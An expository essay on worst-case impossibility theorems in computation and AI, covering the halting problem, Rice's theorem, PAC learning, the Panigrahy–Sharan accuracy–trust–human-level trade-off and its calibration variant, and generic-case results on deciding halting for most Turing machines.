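# Weaker guarantees of safety, trust and general capability that survive worst-case impossibility theorems

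## What worst-case theorems rule out, and how their demands can be weakened

A worst-case guarantee is a promise that holds on every input, or in every environment, however rare. A worst-case impossibility theorem proves that no system of a certain kind can meet a particular guarantee of this sort. Computer scientists have had such theorems since the 1930s, and some recent ones concern artificial intelligence. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no AI system can at once be accurate, trusted to be accurate, and as good as humans on every problem. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no gatekeeper relying on machine-checkable evidence can correctly classify every program an AI agent might submit as safe or unsafe.

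All these theorems have the same logical form: every system of the kind fails on at least one input. That input may differ from one system to the next, and a system may fail only rarely. Researchers therefore do much useful work after an impossibility proof, by weakening the demand for perfection on every input and trying to prove that a real algorithm can meet the weaker demand.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

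The best-known case is the halting problem, the task of telling from a program's text and input whether it will finish or run forever. Textbooks credit Alan Turing's 1937 paper with proving that no program can do this in every case, although Turing never used the word "halting". Martin Davis probably introduced the name in lectures in 1952.

The proof assumes that a perfect checker D exists. Every program is a finite text, so all programs can be numbered. Given a program's number and an input, D always finishes, printing 1 if the program halts on that input and 0 if it does not. D can then be used to write a program G that, on input n, runs D on program n with input n. G loops forever if D prints 1 and halts if D prints 0. G also has a number, g. When G runs on input g, it loops if D prints 1 and halts if D prints 0. D is wrong in both cases, so no perfect checker exists. This is a diagonal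 argument, a proof that defeats a checker by building a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

The diagonal argument shows how to construct, for any program meant to decide halting, a specific case that the program gets wrong. Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, but no procedure can confirm non-halting for every program that runs forever. If one could, alternating between the two procedures would decide every case, which the diagonal argument rules out.

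Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. A semantic property concerns what a program does when it runs ("it returns the square of its input"), not how its text looks ("it contains an if-statement"). A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

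The squaring example shows why the theorem holds. For any program a and input i, we can write a program t that first runs a on i and then returns the square of t's own input. If a halts on i, t is a squaring program; otherwise t never reaches the squaring step. A perfect detector of squaring programs could therefore decide whether any given program halts on a given input, which is impossible. The same argument works for almost any behaviour, including the absence of bugs.

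### How common the bad inputs are

A diagonal argument shows only that each checker fails on at least one input. A checker that always gives an answer must in fact fail on infinitely many, because a finite number of failures could be fixed by adding a table of the right answers. But infinitely many failures can still be a tiny share of all inputs, just as there are infinitely many perfect squares but their share of the numbers up to n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Undecidability alone doesn't tell us whether a checker fails on half of all programs or on one in a billion.

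Measurements suggest that failures can be rare when nobody is trying to produce them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and tested each for a forbidden operation by running it for a fixed number of steps. About 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps missed no unsafe programs among those whose status he could establish. Because these programs were random, there is no particular reason to expect the same rates in code that people or language models write. When someone writes a program to defeat a particular checker, the diagonal recipe produces the bad input every time. In screening code, who writes the programs may therefore matter more than how programs behave in general.

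Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) point out in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* that whether an algorithm can solve the halting problem for "most programs" depends on the programming language. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. If the tape has an end on one side, an algorithm can predict whether machines halt with a success rate that tends to 100 per cent as the machines grow, largely because most machines soon fall off that end. For some other ways of encoding programs, every algorithm fails on a share of programs that does not shrink to zero.

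### Seven weaker demands

*Abstention* means answering "don't know" when an answer might be wrong. A halting checker can run a program for a million steps and answer "halts" if the program stops. It can answer "runs forever" if the machine returns to the same instruction with exactly the same memory contents, because the program will then repeat the same steps forever. In all other cases it abstains, so it never errs. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier takes a similar approach, admitting only extension programs that it can prove safe. Abstaining reduces coverage, the share of cases the system decides. A checker that abstains on everything also never errs, so a result about abstention is of little use unless it limits how often the system abstains.

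*Bounded error under a distribution* allows wrong answers on at most a stated share of inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution. A spam filter meets this demand if it misfiles at most one in a hundred of the messages a company receives. This average-case guarantee gives no assurance about any particular message, so the misfiled one per cent could include every message from the company's bank.

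*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. When a calibrated forecaster announces a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time. This agreement is only on average over many days, so a forecaster can achieve it by announcing the long-run frequency of rain every morning. Exact agreement on every instance is much harder. A given program either halts or doesn't, so the only probabilities that can match exactly are 1 and 0, and always giving the right one would require solving the halting problem.

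*A restricted task family* limits the guarantee to a class of inputs fixed in advance. Pérez-Acle gives the small example of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. A checker can recognise these programs by their form, and all of them are harmless. A much larger family is the programs that use at most m bits of memory, including the bits that record their position in the code. Such a program has at most 2^m possible configurations, so if it is still running after 2^m steps, it has repeated one and will never stop. Halting is therefore decidable for every real computer, but with a million bits of memory, the number of steps to wait has about three hundred thousand digits.

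*A limit on running time* replaces "ever" with "within T steps". Running a program for an hour shows whether it halts within an hour, and the Ethereum blockchain similarly bounds the computation of every transaction. However, a program can pass the test and misbehave one step after the limit. Any checker that is always correct must also run for close to the full time limit on some programs.

*Asymptotic success* is a guarantee about what happens eventually, with or without a known rate. For example, a checker can run a program and display "runs forever" until the program stops, then switch to "halts". For every program, the display is eventually right and changes at most once, but while it shows "runs forever", the user can't tell from it whether it will change later.

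*Access to help* lets the system consult an outside source of answers, as when a robot asks a supervisor before doing something it cannot undo. Theorists often model the helper as an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of one kind. A machine with a halting oracle can decide whether any ordinary program halts, but it cannot decide which machines with that same oracle halt, because the diagonal argument also applies to them. Human help takes time and may be wrong.

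### Probably approximately correct learning

Many guarantees combine several of these weakenings. The standard example is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, introduced by Leslie Valiant in 1984. Karlin (2017), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, explains it with a spam filter. A learner receives m messages, each drawn independently from some distribution D and correctly labeled as spam or not spam, and picks a rule h from a class H of candidate rules. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh message from D. The class H is PAC-learnable if some learner, for every D and all positive ε and δ, picks a rule with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ when given enough examples. "Approximately correct" refers to the tolerated error ε, and "probably" refers to δ, the chance that an unrepresentative sample leads the learner to pick a bad rule.

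For a finite class that contains the true rule, a learner can choose any rule that fits all its examples, provided that

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where |H| is the number of rules in the class and ln is the natural logarithm. Bigham (2003), in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, derives the bound in a few lines. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no greater than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

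Suppose each rule fits in 20 bits, so |H| = 2^20, or about a million rules, and set ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. Then ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 6.91. Their sum is 20.77, and dividing it by ε gives about 2,080 examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 69 examples, and cutting δ to one in a million adds about 690. Halving the tolerated error ε has a larger effect, since it doubles the number of examples.

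The bound depends heavily on H being small. If H contains every yes-or-no rule on 20-bit inputs, it has 2^(2^20) rules, and the formula requires about 73 million examples, although only about a million different inputs exist. The bound also assumes that H contains the true rule. Without that assumption, Karlin gives a different bound, m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²), under which every rule's error on the sample is within ε of its true error. With the earlier values of |H|, ε and δ, this requires about 107,000 examples, and even the best rule in H may have a high error.

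PAC learning assumes nothing about what D looks like, but the examples and the later test cases must both come from D, and the guarantee covers only D. A rule with an error of 1 per cent under D may be wrong on every message of some rare type. If messages of that type become fifty times as common after deployment, the error can rise to 50 per cent, and if only such messages arrive, it can reach 100 per cent. An adversary who can choose the inputs will look for these cases. The learner also needs correct labels, a form of help that no algorithm could provide in full for a question like halting.

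### Why coin flips do not help

In PAC learning, the randomness comes from the draw of the examples. Letting the checker itself flip coins, and accepting some chance of a wrong answer on any input, does not get around undecidability. Pérez-Acle proves in an appendix that if a coin-flipping checker gives the correct yes-or-no answer with probability at least 2/3 on every program, then some deterministic algorithm always finishes and is always right, which would make the question decidable.

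At stage s, the deterministic algorithm runs the classifier for s steps on each of the 2^s possible sequences of s coin flips, and records the share of runs that have returned "yes" and the share that have returned "no". Neither share can fall as s grows. The share for the correct answer climbs towards a limit of at least 2/3, so it passes one half at some finite stage, while the share for the wrong answer never exceeds 1/3. The algorithm waits until one answer's share passes one half and returns that answer. This is too slow to be practical, as stage 50 alone involves more than a million billion runs, but undecidability concerns whether any algorithm exists, however slow. The same argument works if the classifier is correct with any fixed probability above one half. If the required probability is exactly one half, a single coin toss meets it without reading the program.

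The result applies only to classifiers that must work on every program. It does not rule out a classifier that is right on two thirds of the programs drawn from some distribution, though such a classifier may be certain to fail on the remaining third no matter how often it flips its coins. Randomness also adds nothing for a checker that may abstain but never gives a wrong answer because, as Bienvenu and colleagues observe, a deterministic search through all the possible coin flips can replace it.

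## Accurate, trusted and as good as humans on every problem

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2026) proves that, under strict mathematical definitions, an AI system can have at most two of three desirable properties: it makes no false claims, its users can assume that it makes none, and it reasons at least as well as humans do. If a system makes no false claims and some people assume this, those people can solve a problem that the system cannot.

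Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California published the result in September 2025 as *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. In that version they called accuracy "safety" and human-level reasoning "AGI". They changed both terms for the version at FORC 2026, a symposium on the foundations of responsible computing. The new terms fit the mathematics better. A system that never makes a false claim can still do harm, for instance by giving a poisoner correct instructions, and the theorem doesn't cover that kind of safety.

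### The four definitions

An *AI system* takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains, for example by answering "don't know". It may be randomised, so it can answer an instance on some runs and abstain on others. It doesn't have to supply a proof with its answer.

A system is *accurate* if, for every instance, it either answers correctly or abstains. For a randomised system, any answer it gives with non-zero probability must be correct, so one false answer to one instance, even in only one run out of a billion, makes it inaccurate.

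A set of people H *trusts* a system if every member of H assumes that the system is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof, tests or both, and it may be wrong. The 2025 version described trust as scientific acceptance that the system is safe, while the 2026 definition also covers trust by a small group or a single user.

A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has a non-zero probability of solving each instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. It fails this definition if there is even one instance that a human can easily and provably solve but the system has no chance of solving.

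The last definition is very demanding, since a system fails it by missing a single instance. Panigrahy and Sharan defend it with an example from chess. If most human players could solve certain positions without much difficulty and a supposedly human-level system struggled with them, we would say that the system lacked some part of human cognition. The definition is also lax in a way the paper doesn't mention. A coin flip solves every yes-or-no question with probability one half, so it counts as human-level on all such questions. It is inaccurate, but if its users wrongly trusted it, it would have two of the three properties. A system that always abstains is accurate and people can trust it without risk, so it has a different two.

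### The proof for program verification

The main proof concerns program verification. A program is *well-behaved* if it halts on every input. The AI system A reads a program and answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". The simplest version of the proof assumes that A uses no randomness and always finishes. Consider a program G, which Panigrahy and Sharan call the Gödel program:

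1. Run A on the text of G. (A standard construction gives a program access to its own text.)
2. If A answers "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, return 0 and stop.

Suppose that A is accurate. If A answered "well-behaved", G would loop forever and the answer would be false, so A must give some other answer. G then returns 0 on every input, so it is well-behaved. The answer "not well-behaved" would also be false, so A must abstain.

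So far this is the diagonal argument behind the halting problem. Trust adds a step, because anyone who assumes that A is accurate can read the previous paragraph as a short proof that G is well-behaved. They then have a provably correct solution to an instance that A has no chance of solving, so A lacks human-level reasoning. A could follow the same reasoning but could not act on it, because answering "well-behaved" would make G loop.

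The full proof drops both assumptions about A. If A might run forever, G can't simply run it, since G might then run forever as well. G instead takes two inputs: a program P, and a trace T, which is a step-by-step record of a supposed run of A on P. It works as follows:

1. Check that every step of T is one that A could really take on P. If not, stop.
2. If the trace ends with the answer "well-behaved", run P on the pair (P, T) and return its output with the word "Not" in front.
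3. If the trace ends in any other way, return 0.

Checking a finite record always finishes. The only step that might not halt is running P, and G runs P only if a genuine run of A has certified P as well-behaved. If A is accurate, P halts, so G also halts and is therefore well-behaved.

Suppose that some genuine trace T\* ends with A answering "well-behaved" about G itself. When G runs on the pair (G, T\*), it checks the trace, finds it valid, and runs G on (G, T\*) again so that it can return that output with "Not" in front. The output of G on this input would have to equal the same output with an extra word added, which is impossible, so G would keep calling itself forever. A's answer would then be false, so an accurate A never gives it.

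Panigrahy and Sharan state this last step for any A, but it requires A to be accurate. A system that answers "well-behaved" about every program is wrong about G. The theorem is unaffected, because it concerns only accurate systems.

The full version also clarifies what trust contributes. G halts on every input if every program that A certifies does halt when G runs it. To certify G, A would therefore have to come close to certifying its own accuracy. This resembles Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove the standard formula expressing its own consistency. The people in H assume that A is accurate, so they don't have to prove it.

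### Planning, harmful behaviour and graph search

A planning problem consists of states, moves between them, a start and a goal. The task is to find a sequence of moves from the start to the goal, or to prove that none exists. Panigrahy and Sharan approach planning through the question of whether a program halts on a particular input. They build a program that takes the text of a program P, queries A on whether P halts when given its own text, stops if A outputs "does not halt", and loops forever otherwise. When this program is given its own text, it can stop only if A outputs "does not halt". That output would be false, so an accurate A never gives it, and the program runs forever.

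This becomes a planning problem if each configuration of the running program is a state, each computation step is a move, and halting is the goal. No sequence of moves reaches the goal, and there is a short proof of this, but an accurate, trusted system outputs "don't know". If A always finishes, say because it has a time limit, the program can instead be written to halt unless A answers that it halts. People who trust A can then prove that a successful plan exists, but A cannot answer correctly.

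The theorem also extends to every non-trivial property of what programs do, the same properties that Rice's theorem covers. For example, call a program harmless if it never enters certain states defined in advance as harmful. The Gödel program for this property runs A on the Gödel program's own text. If A answers "harmless", the Gödel program then runs a harmful program, and otherwise it runs a harmless one. An accurate A therefore can't answer "harmless", so the Gödel program is harmless, and people who trust A can prove it. This version requires that A always finishes and never enters a harmful state while running, since any program that runs A would enter that state too.

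The gap also exists for decidable problems such as graph reachability. The task is to say whether one point in a finite network connects to another, given a short program that lists each point's neighbours. With enough time, a system can always find the answer by searching. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that, for any size T, there is a network of that size on which an accurate, trusted, deterministic system must answer "don't know" if it runs for at most T − c steps, where c is a fixed constant. Yet a proof of constant length shows that the second point is unreachable.

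The program behind this result runs A on the question "does this program halt within T steps?" It stops if A answers no, and otherwise loops. If A answers no after T′ steps, the program stops at step T′ + c, where c is a constant. If T′ + c is less than T, A's answer is false. A can therefore give the correct answer only after nearly T steps. With T equal to a billion billion, a machine that performs a billion steps per second would need about 32 years. The human proof stays the same length however large T is.

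### Relaxations that leave the theorem standing

Several weaker guarantees that get around other impossibility theorems do not help here. Allowing the system to abstain, for example, changes nothing because the definition of accuracy already permits it. The system can abstain as often as it likes, but it must abstain on an instance that people can solve, so it falls short of human-level reasoning.

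Randomising A's answers doesn't avoid the contradiction either. If A answered "well-behaved" about G with any probability above zero, some possible run would end with that answer. The trace of that run would be a valid input to G and produce the same contradiction. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the proof depends only on which traces are possible, so it applies to large language models as well as to any other program.

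A limit on running time leaves the gap in place, as the graph result shows.

A developer could also train a new system, A′, to answer "well-behaved" about the old G, the instance A missed. That answer is correct, since the old G runs A and not A′. But A′ has its own Gödel program, which an accurate A′ cannot certify. Pairing A with a second system that handles the instances A misses also fails, because the pair is itself a system with its own Gödel program.

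### Calibration within 0.25

The most substantial relaxation in the paper replaces accuracy with a form of calibration. If A answers "halts" with probability p > 0 on program P and input I, the probability that P halts on I must be within 0.25 of p. The same condition links the probability of answering "does not halt" to the probability that P doesn't halt. The definition requires nothing of A on inputs where it always abstains. By Theorem 24, for every calibrated system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but on which the system abstains with probability 1.

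The proof needs a program whose behavior depends on how often A gives an answer, and a single run reveals little about a probability. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore use best-arm identification, a method from the study of slot machines that finds which of two machines pays out more often by playing both repeatedly. Here the two machines are a fair coin and A, run on the new program's own text. If the method finds that A answers "halts" more often than the coin lands heads, the program loops forever. Otherwise it halts. The method is wrong with probability at most 0.01.

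Let p be the probability that A answers "halts" about this program. No positive value of p satisfies the calibration condition:

| Value of p | What the program does | Chance that it halts | Chance that calibration requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| p > 0.5 | Almost always finds that A pays more often, and loops | At most 0.01 | More than 0.25 |
| p = 0.5 | Usually keeps playing forever, because the machines are equal | At most 0.1 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 |
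| 0 < p < 0.5 | Almost always finds that the coin pays more often, and halts | At least 0.99 | Less than 0.75 |

The case p = 0.5 needs a separate argument because the method's guarantee covers only unequal machines. Suppose that when the machines are equal, the method stops within some number of plays with probability above 0.1. If p were instead very slightly above or below 0.5, the results of those plays would have almost the same probabilities, so the method would stop and pick each machine about as often. For at least one of these values of p, it would pick the wrong machine more often than its guarantee allows.

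The only remaining case is p = 0, where the coin clearly pays more often. The program therefore halts with probability at least 0.99, but A never answers "halts".

### How much the calibration theorem proves

Panigrahy and Sharan don't discuss the following points, which come from working through their definition and proof.

Their calibration condition must hold for every individual program. If a program without randomness halts, a calibrated system must answer "halts" either at least 75 per cent of the time or never. If the program doesn't halt, the system may answer "halts" at most 25 per cent of the time. So whenever the system answers "halts" with positive probability, anyone can run it repeatedly and use the frequency of that answer to determine whether the program halts, with as little doubt as they like. The tolerance of 0.25 therefore weakens the requirement much less than it seems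 to. Theorem 24 doesn't rule out the different condition of calibration on average over a long series of statements.

The theorem also holds for tolerances other than 0.25. With the 0.01 error rate in the proof, the same cases rule out any tolerance below 0.4, and with a smaller error rate they rule out any tolerance below 0.5. At 0.5 the theorem fails, but only because calibration becomes meaningless. A system that answers "halts" or "does not halt" by tossing a coin gives each answer with probability 0.5. The permitted range then runs from 0 to 1, so the system is calibrated on every program without examining any of them.

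The paper calls calibration a relaxation of accuracy, but some accurate systems aren't calibrated. Suppose a program halts, and a system asked about it answers "halts" on one run in ten and abstains on the other nine. The system is accurate because it never makes a false claim. But calibration would require the program's probability of halting to be at most 0.35, and that probability is 1.

The theorem is also slightly stronger than its proof supports. The three cases show that A never answers "halts" about the program, but A could still sometimes answer "does not halt" instead of abstaining. Suppose it does so on 20 per cent of runs and abstains on the rest. The definition then requires the program's probability of not halting to be at most 0.45, and the actual probability is at most 0.01. The proof therefore doesn't rule out A giving this wrong answer up to about a quarter of the time.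 In the theorem, "abstains with probability 1" should be "answers 'halts' with probability 0". The conclusion about human-level reasoning still holds, because people can prove that the program halts and A never gives that answer.

### Weaker trust, tolerated errors and average success

People could also avoid the impossibility result by trusting the system a little less than completely, tolerating a small share of errors, or judging its capability on average. The paper doesn't work through these three options.

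Suppose first that the people in H consider the system accurate with probability 1 − ε, as they reasonably might after extensive testing. They know that G is well-behaved if A is accurate, so they can conclude that G is well-behaved with probability at least 1 − ε, but this isn't a proof. G therefore no longer counts against the system under the definition of human-level reasoning, and the theorem doesn't apply. A gap between these people and the system remains, because they can be 99.9 per cent confident of an answer that an accurate A can never give.

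Weaker trust achieves even less for a deterministic system with a time limit. Anyone can run A on the simple version of G and see it answer "don't know". The record of that run proves that G returns 0, without assuming that A is accurate. If a computer's record counts as a human proof, an accurate system of this kind lacks human-level reasoning whether or not anyone trusts it. Trust only shortens the proof from a full run of A to a few lines. Trust matters more in the full version, where G has infinitely many possible inputs, which no finite number of runs could check.

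The second way out is to tolerate errors on a small share of inputs. Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (Today in Science History, *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). Tolerating errors can stop the Gödel program from counting against the system A, but it doesn't help A solve the program, because no correct answer is available. If A answers "well-behaved" about the simple G, G loops and the answer is false. If A answers "not well-behaved", G halts and the answer is false again. If A answers "don't know", it has missed a program that halts.

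The allowance also weakens what people can prove. If they assume only that A is wrong on at most one program in a thousand, they can't show that the full version of G always halts, because G might run a program that A has wrongly certified. The theorem then no longer applies because people have lost that proof, but the system is no more capable than before.

Judging capability on average is a more plausible way out. We could require the system to solve at least 99 per cent of the instances drawn from a stated distribution, instead of every instance that a human can solve. The system could then be perfectly accurate and completely trusted, and still abstain on its Gödel program, as long as such programs made up less than 1 per cent of the distribution. The theorem neither rules out such a system nor shows that one exists. A positive result would require an algorithm with a proven success rate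 on a particular task, or tests that measure the rate.

Gödel programs may be rare in a random sample, but they are easy to construct deliberately. In one of Pérez-Acle's simulations, a program that defeats a given checker is only a few hundred characters long, even when the time limit is large.

### The worst-case objection

An obvious objection is that the theorem relies on a contrived program that nobody would seriously write. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system with the limitation could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They reply that Gödel's and Turing's results were also about worst cases and still marked the limits of mathematics and computation. They also argue that the money going into accurate or reliable human-level systems makes it worth knowing where the limits lie. More speculatively, they add that programs that query the AI system about themselves may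 become plausible once systems are general-purpose.

The first part of the reply justifies studying the theorem, but it doesn't show that the missed instances matter to users. The speculative part matters more in practice, although a program causes trouble only if it calls A on itself and then does something that makes A's answer false.

This could happen without any plan to defeat the checker. Suppose an installation script submits its own full text to A to check whether it is harmless. If A outputs "harmless", the script opens a downloaded file, and otherwise it stops. If the file is harmful, the script is a Gödel program for harmlessness, since approval makes it harmful and any other result keeps it harmless. A must therefore abstain, even though the script will then do no harm. But the user loses nothing in this case, because the abstention only prevents a harmful file from being opened.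 For someone deciding whether to use such a system, the number of useful programs it doesn't certify matters more than the existence of one it can't.

### How the claim differs from the Penrose–Lucas argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can equal the human mind. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) restates both arguments. Lucas takes any machine to be a concrete instance of a formal system. For any consistent system that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel's method yields a formula that is in effect the claim that the formula itself cannot be proved in the system. The system cannot prove this formula, but a human can see that it is true. Penrose imagines a mathematician who supposes that he is some sound formal system, derives a truth that the system cannot prove, and concludes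 that he is not that system.

The argument requires a person to see that the Gödel formula is true. To do that, they must know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows this for a system as complex as a human mind. Panigrahy and Sharan report that a core objection to the argument is that humans can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

Their own theorem avoids the difficulty by making the doubtful premise an explicit condition. They claim only that if a system is accurate and certain people assume it is, those people can prove something that the system can't output. If nobody makes the assumption, the theorem yields no gap. They don't claim that humans can recognise an accurate system, or that human reasoning is superior in general. They note that it is error-prone and limited by time and memory.

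The theorem also doesn't require human minds to be more than machines. A second AI system that assumed A to be accurate could write the same short proof about G. People can have the same limitation as A. Suppose a lamp is wired to switch on at noon unless Anna predicts that it will. Anna can't correctly predict that it will switch on, but anyone else, human or computer, who knows that she makes no false predictions can. The theorem shows a gap between whoever's answer controls the outcome and everyone else. This weakens the comparison with chess, because a chess position doesn't change when the player announces an evaluation.

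Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, challenges the Penrose–Lucas argument in a different way. He argues that formal arithmetic can verify its own consistency, if consistency means what the mathematician David Hilbert meant by it. Gödel's theorem concerns a single formula about all numbers. Artemov replaces that formula with a series of statements, one for each derivation, that the derivation doesn't end in a contradiction. He gives a method for proving each statement and proves within arithmetic that the method always works. He accepts Gödel's theorem but holds that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves.

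Even if Artemov is right about Hilbert, A still can't certify its Gödel program, G. A can confirm that G halts on any particular input by running it until it stops, much as Artemov's method treats derivations one at a time. But A can't answer "well-behaved" for all inputs at once, because the trace of that answer would be an input on which G never stops.

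## Deciding whether programs halt, for most programs

The theorem of Panigrahy and Sharan does not rule out a system that never errs and only rarely abstains. *The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) describes such a system for the halting problem on one common model of a computer. It is a fast algorithm that gives no wrong answers, and the share of programs it decides tends to 100 per cent as the programs grow. The proof also shows that such a high success rate can be of little use.

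### Counting programs by their states

The computer is a Turing machine whose tape has a left edge and extends infinitely to the right, with a 0 or a 1 in each square. The machine has n working states and a separate halt state. Its program is a table with 2n entries, one for each combination of a working state and the symbol under the head. Each entry specifies the next state, the symbol to write and whether to move left or right. There are n + 1 possible next states, two symbols and two directions, so each entry can be filled in 4(n + 1) ways, and there are (4(n + 1))^(2n) programs with n states. A machine that tries to move left from the first square falls off the tape and stops. Hamkins and Miasnikov don't count this as halting, because the machine never reaches its halt state.

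The asymptotic probability of a set of programs is the limit, as n grows, of the share of n-state programs that belong to the set. Mathematicians call a set generic if this limit is 1 and negligible if it is 0. A generic set contains more than 99 per cent of n-state programs, or any other percentage below 100, once n is large enough.

As a warm-up, Hamkins and Miasnikov consider the programs whose tables never mention the halt state. These programs obviously can't halt, and a checker can recognise them by reading the table. Each entry can now be filled in only 4n ways, so their share of all n-state programs is

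(4n / 4(n + 1))^(2n) = (n / (n + 1))^(2n).

Since (1 + 1/n)^n tends to e, about 2.718, the share tends to 1/e², or about 13.5 per cent. It is already 14.9 per cent at ten states. The calculation does not depend on the tape having an edge, so it also holds for a tape that is infinite in both directions.

### Falling off the tape

The main algorithm runs the program on a blank tape until the machine halts, falls off the tape, or enters some state for the second time. It outputs "halts" in the first case and "does not halt" in the second. In the third case it abstains, because the tape may have changed since the first visit and the machine may not be in a loop. With only n working states, one of these events must happen within n steps, so the algorithm is fast.

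The harder part is to show that it rarely abstains. We can fill in the table at random, one entry at a time, as the machine needs each entry. When n is large, the next state is nearly always one that the machine has not visited. With a million states, the chance of revisiting a state within the first 100 steps is about 0.5 per cent, and for any fixed number of steps this chance tends to zero as n grows.

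As long as the machine keeps entering new states, it uses new entries, half of which send the head left and half right, so the head moves like a random walk. In half of all programs, the head falls off the tape at the first step. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk on a line eventually reaches every position with probability 1, so the head would eventually fall off in the other programs too if they never repeated a state. To decide more than 99 per cent of programs, we pick a number of steps within which nearly all random walks fall off, and then pick n so large that hardly any program repeats a state within that many steps. The same method works for any target below 100 per cent.

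Hamkins and Miasnikov give no rate of convergence, but their proof allows an estimate. A random walk stays on the tape for k steps with probability about 0.8/√k, and the first repeated state typically comes after on the order of √n steps. Averaging over when the repeat occurs, the share of programs left undecided is about 0.82 divided by the fourth root of n. That is 8 per cent at 10,000 states and 2.6 per cent at a million. Reducing it to 1 per cent takes about 46 million states.

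### A majority of trivial programs

Nearly all the programs that the algorithm decides fall off the tape, which counts as not halting. If it counted as halting, almost every program would halt. As it is, programs that halt have asymptotic probability 0, so a checker that printed "does not halt" without looking at the program would also be right for a share of programs that tends to 100 per cent. The algorithm improves on that checker only by abstaining where it might be wrong.

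The same triviality settles other undecidable questions for most programs. If the input is a row of 1s, a machine that falls off the tape after reading ten squares will also fall off on every longer row, so it can produce an output for only finitely many inputs. Hamkins and Miasnikov conclude that almost every program computes a function defined on a finite set. The negligible remainder includes any program that doubles whatever number it receives, and practically every other program that anyone would want to run.

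The theorem is one result in generic-case complexity, the study of how hard a problem is when an algorithm may ignore a negligible set of inputs. Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Report on Generic Case Complexity*, trace the field to group theory, where researchers noticed in the 1990s that simple strategies often worked on undecidable problems. One example is the Post correspondence problem. The input is a list of pairs of words, and the question is whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, has first words that join up to spell the same text as its second words. No algorithm can answer this in every case. But in any solution, one word of the opening pair must begin the other, so if no pair has this feature, the answer is no. For 20 pairs of random words over a two-letter alphabet, each up to 20 letters long, their bound implies that this test settles all but about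 one input in 2,500.

An algorithm that is fast on most inputs, but not all, can still be useful. The simplex algorithm, which finds the best way to allocate resources under linear constraints, takes exponential time on some specially built inputs. Gilman and colleagues point out that people run it hundreds of times a day and it almost always finishes quickly. Its easy inputs, unlike those of the halting algorithm, are the problems people want to solve.

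### How the count depends on the machine and the language

The random-walk argument works only if the machine can run off an edge or land on a square that stops it. It still works on a half-plane, or on an infinite plane with one such square, because a random walk in two dimensions also reaches every square. It fails for a tape that is infinite in both directions, which has neither. Hamkins and Miasnikov called this dependence on the model unsatisfactory and asked whether their theorem holds for two-way tapes. *Generic case completeness* (2016) still lists the question as open.

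Changing which tables count can reverse the result even when the tape has an edge. Rybalov (2017), in *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines*, considers tables in which high-numbered states may not appear near the beginning. Every Turing machine has an equivalent of this form. No algorithm decides halting on any generic set of these tables, whether the tape is one-way or two-way. The restriction presumably removes the large supply of unvisited states that the random walk needs from its first steps.

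A programming language can be rigged just as easily to make halting decidable for most programs. Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Universality and Almost Decidability*, number the programs of an ordinary language and define a new language in which program y² does what program y did in the old one. All other programs stop at once and print 0. The new language can express everything the old one could, but only a thousand of its first million programs can do anything other than print 0, so a checker can decide whether nearly all of them halt by testing whether a program's number is a perfect square.

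Valmari (2014), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls this kind of effect "an anomaly stealing the result". His example is SpaciousC++, a version of C++ in which a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Ordinary C++ has a similar problem if we count all strings of characters, because almost every long string contains a syntax error and never runs.

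The share of programs a checker can decide also depends on what input they receive. If a compiler stops reading at the end of a complete program and ignores the text after it, most long files contain a short program followed by junk. To decide whether these programs halt on an empty input, a checker needs only a finite table of answers for short programs. Valmari proves that a large enough table reduces the undecided share below any chosen level, although no general method can compute the table. If each program instead receives its own file as input, the junk becomes part of the input and the table no longer works. Every checker then fails on at least some fixed share of programs at infinitely many file sizes.

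### Copies of hard programs

Negative results in this area mostly rely on a hard program having many copies. If a machine M has m states, adding states that M never enters gives a larger machine that behaves exactly like M. In a table for n states, M fixes 2m entries and leaves the others free, so these copies make up a fraction 1/(4(n + 1))^(2m) of all n-state programs. This fraction shrinks as n grows, but much more slowly than an exponential such as 1/2^n.

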